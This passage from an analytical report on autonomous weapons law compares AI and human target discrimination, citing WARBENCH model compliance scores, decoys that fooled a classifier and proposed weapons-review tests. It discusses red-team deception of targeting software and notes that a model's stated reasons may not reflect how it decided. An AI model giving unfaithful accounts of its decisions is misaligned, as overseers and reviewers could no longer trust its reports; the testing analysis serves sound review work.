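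Engineers held similar views at the time. A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine described systems that depend on computer vision as likely to be extremely unreliable in new situations, and noted that war consists of such situations.

Parts of this case are out of date. It is no longer true that networks can't handle context at all, because the best models in *WARBENCH* picked out up to 90% of the legal limits in a written scenario. The claim about unfamiliar situations is also weaker now that general-purpose models recognise objects without task-specific training, although the stuffed birds show that such situations can still cause problems.

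The claim about hidden failures has held up much better. A network trained on birds at long range and drones at short range could score well just by measuring distance, and its scores wouldn't reveal the fault. Language models can write out reasons for a decision, and Li and colleagues found that reasoning before answering improved compliance. But the written reason may not be what produced the decision, so it only partly meets Hughes's demand for explanation.

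Schieman also argues that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct wouldn't learn that it must never intentionally target civilians. At best it would learn something close to that rule, with exceptions nobody chose. Engineers can add explicit rules, such as an absolute ban on firing at a marked ambulance, but these work only if the software recognises the ambulance. They can also give a language model the legal rule itself as an instruction. This weakens Schieman's objection but doesn't remove it, because even the best models sometimes fail to follow their instructions.

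The best models may also be too large to run on the weapon. A drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio needs a model on board, and the small models tested in *WARBENCH* performed badly and were slow. Each took around half a minute per decision on a gaming laptop, during which a munition flying at 50 metres per second would cover about 1.4 km. Compressing the models made them somewhat faster but reduced their compliance to between 7.5 and 14.5%. Two of the three small models date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better, but success with a large model in a data centre doesn't show that a weapon could carry a model as good.

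### How well people do the same job

Critics often compare machines with an ideal soldier. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, observes that nearly all critiques rest on the machine not being human, and challenges them. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, goes further and argues that human control may become unnecessary for compliance with the law, or even hinder it. Both arguments depend partly on how often people make mistakes.

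People misidentify things in the sky. In November and December 2024, thousands of Americans reported seeing drones at night, first in New Jersey and then across the north-east and beyond. Federal investigators examined more than 5,000 reports and found no evidence of a threat. Most of the objects were authorised drones, ordinary aircraft and other routine things. A former governor of Maryland filmed what he thought were large drones above his house, but several people recognised the constellation Orion in his video.

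Mistaken reports of drones near a college in New Jersey kept a medical helicopter from collecting the victim of a car crash. The Transportation Security Administration later traced those reports to three aircraft approaching a nearby airport. The aircraft had appeared to hover because they were flying straight towards the observers.

These reports don't give an error rate for human observers, because nobody counted the people who saw an aeroplane and correctly ignored it. News coverage also led people to expect drones. At about 82 false alarms a day, the experimental radar classifier described earlier would produce 5,000 in two months, roughly the number of reports made by thousands of worried witnesses. Some of those witnesses, however, had seen real drones.

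There seem to be no controlled studies of people telling drones from birds. The nearest experiments test whether people notice a target at all. In one, pilots in a small Cessna had 40 close encounters with a moving quadcopter and saw it in 12 of them, according to the aviation news report AIN's *Study* (2019). They saw only 3 of 22 motionless drones. The farthest sighting was at about 700 metres, which would have left 21 seconds to avoid a collision, and the nearest was at 65 metres, which would have left two seconds at the same speed.

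The human eye can resolve about a sixtieth of a degree, so a drone 35 cm wide shrinks to a point at about 1.2 km, whereas the telephoto camera still records it 13 pixels wide at 2 km. A person looking at the camera's picture has the same pixels as the software, but the software may still do better. *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (2024) found that software did better than people at detecting distant objects in thermal images.

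None of this shows that machines are better at judging people. Soldiers have a lifetime of experience with frightened, angry and injured people, while pilots have no comparable experience with quadcopters. A fair comparison would give soldiers and software the same footage and the same few seconds to decide, then count how many civilians and surrendering soldiers each would have shot.

### Perfection, a reasonable soldier or the best alternative

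Requiring perfect discrimination is too strict a test because it would also rule out every rifle. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible, which doesn't mean they must succeed every time.

Wood prefers the standard of a reasonable commander, judged on the information available at the time. It goes back to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. An American tribunal acquitted him of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly thought the destruction necessary, on the facts as they appeared to him. The standard suits people who have to decide under fire, but it could reward an army for buying weapons with poor sensors, because a commander whose weapon detects less would be judged on less information. The duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm partly offsets this incentive.

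Comparing a weapon with the best available alternative is the fairest of the three tests, because that alternative is what the army would otherwise use. The comparison has to cover total harm as well as harm per attack. Suppose soldiers mistakenly hit a civilian in 1% of attacks and an autonomous weapon does so in 0.5%. If the weapon lets the army make 10,000 attacks instead of 1,000, these mistakes rise from 10 to 50. The campaign group Article 36 argues that AI targeting has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation. It says imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered.

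Software errors can also repeat in a way that human errors don't. If one soldier misreads an unfamiliar gesture of surrender, the soldier beside him may still read it correctly. A thousand weapons running the same software would probably all misread it until somebody changed the software. An average error rate doesn't reflect this risk, so a weapon that makes fewer errors than soldiers on average could still cause a massacre in unusual conditions.

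### What a weapons review would have to test

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Jevglevskaja explains in *International Law and Weapons Review* that a weapon fails outright only if it is inherently unlawful or if there are no circumstances in which it could be used lawfully. An autonomous gun that is lawful on an empty sea would therefore pass, even if it would be disastrous in a town. The conditions attached to the approval therefore matter more than the approval itself. Jevglevskaja adds that states have implemented the article poorly.

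The tests on birds and drones suggest what those conditions should rest on:

| Lesson from drone tests | What to demand of a weapon that could strike people |
|---|---|
| Count false alarms per hour | Count protected people marked as targets per hour, separately from other errors |
| Report each site separately | Test in every kind of place where the army plans to use the weapon, and approve it only for those |
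| Test on unseen targets | Keep whole uniforms, emblems, gestures and places out of the training data |

Counting errors per hour matters because a weapon's software classifies the same person many times. Suppose 200 civilians an hour walk down a street, each in view for one minute, and the software classifies each of them once a second. It makes 12,000 classifications an hour. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the software marks a civilian as a target more than once an hour on average, even though it is 99.99% accurate.

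Results also have to be reported separately for each kind of terrain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for the quality of its military decisions in open or desert terrain, but 0.80 in towns. Phi-3 Mini, one of the small models, fell from 0.39 to 0.16. An average over all terrain would be most misleading about towns, where most of the civilians are. The *Field Manual Multi-Domain Scenario Catalogue* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, could help reviewers choose the settings. It contains realistic scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about the law.

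A test on unseen targets should include attempts to deceive the weapon. Stuffed birds fooled Ullah and colleagues' stronger model in most of its decisions, but a reviewer who had tested it only on ordinary intruders, birds and civilian drones would have had little reason to suspect this. For a weapon aimed at people, a separate team should devise disguises, false surrenders and unfamiliar gestures, and keep them secret from the engineers until the test.

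The number of trials needed is a serious obstacle. As with birds, showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake. At five minutes for each staged surrender, the trials would take 2,500 hours. Trials with the same twenty actors in the same field also would not be independent.

Reviewers also need to know how a weapon will behave in normal use before they can judge it. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* warns that AI can perform unreliably and that its lack of transparency makes testing harder. Hughes's objection is strongest here, because a reviewer who doesn't know why a network succeeded in a trial can't be sure it will succeed in another town.

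Updates add to the work of legal review. A review normally happens once, before an army fields a weapon, but armies retrain and modify AI throughout its use. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) discusses when a change makes a weapon new enough to need another review. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would require a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

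Small changes can meet that test. Adding one sentence made the stuffed birds fool the model much less often, and deleting it would presumably undo the improvement. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to use less memory cut its legal compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Engineers might consider either change routine maintenance. Reviewers could make retesting cheaper by recording the staged trials and replaying them through every new version of the software, but they would need new recordings whenever the army changed the sensor or the enemy changed its uniforms.
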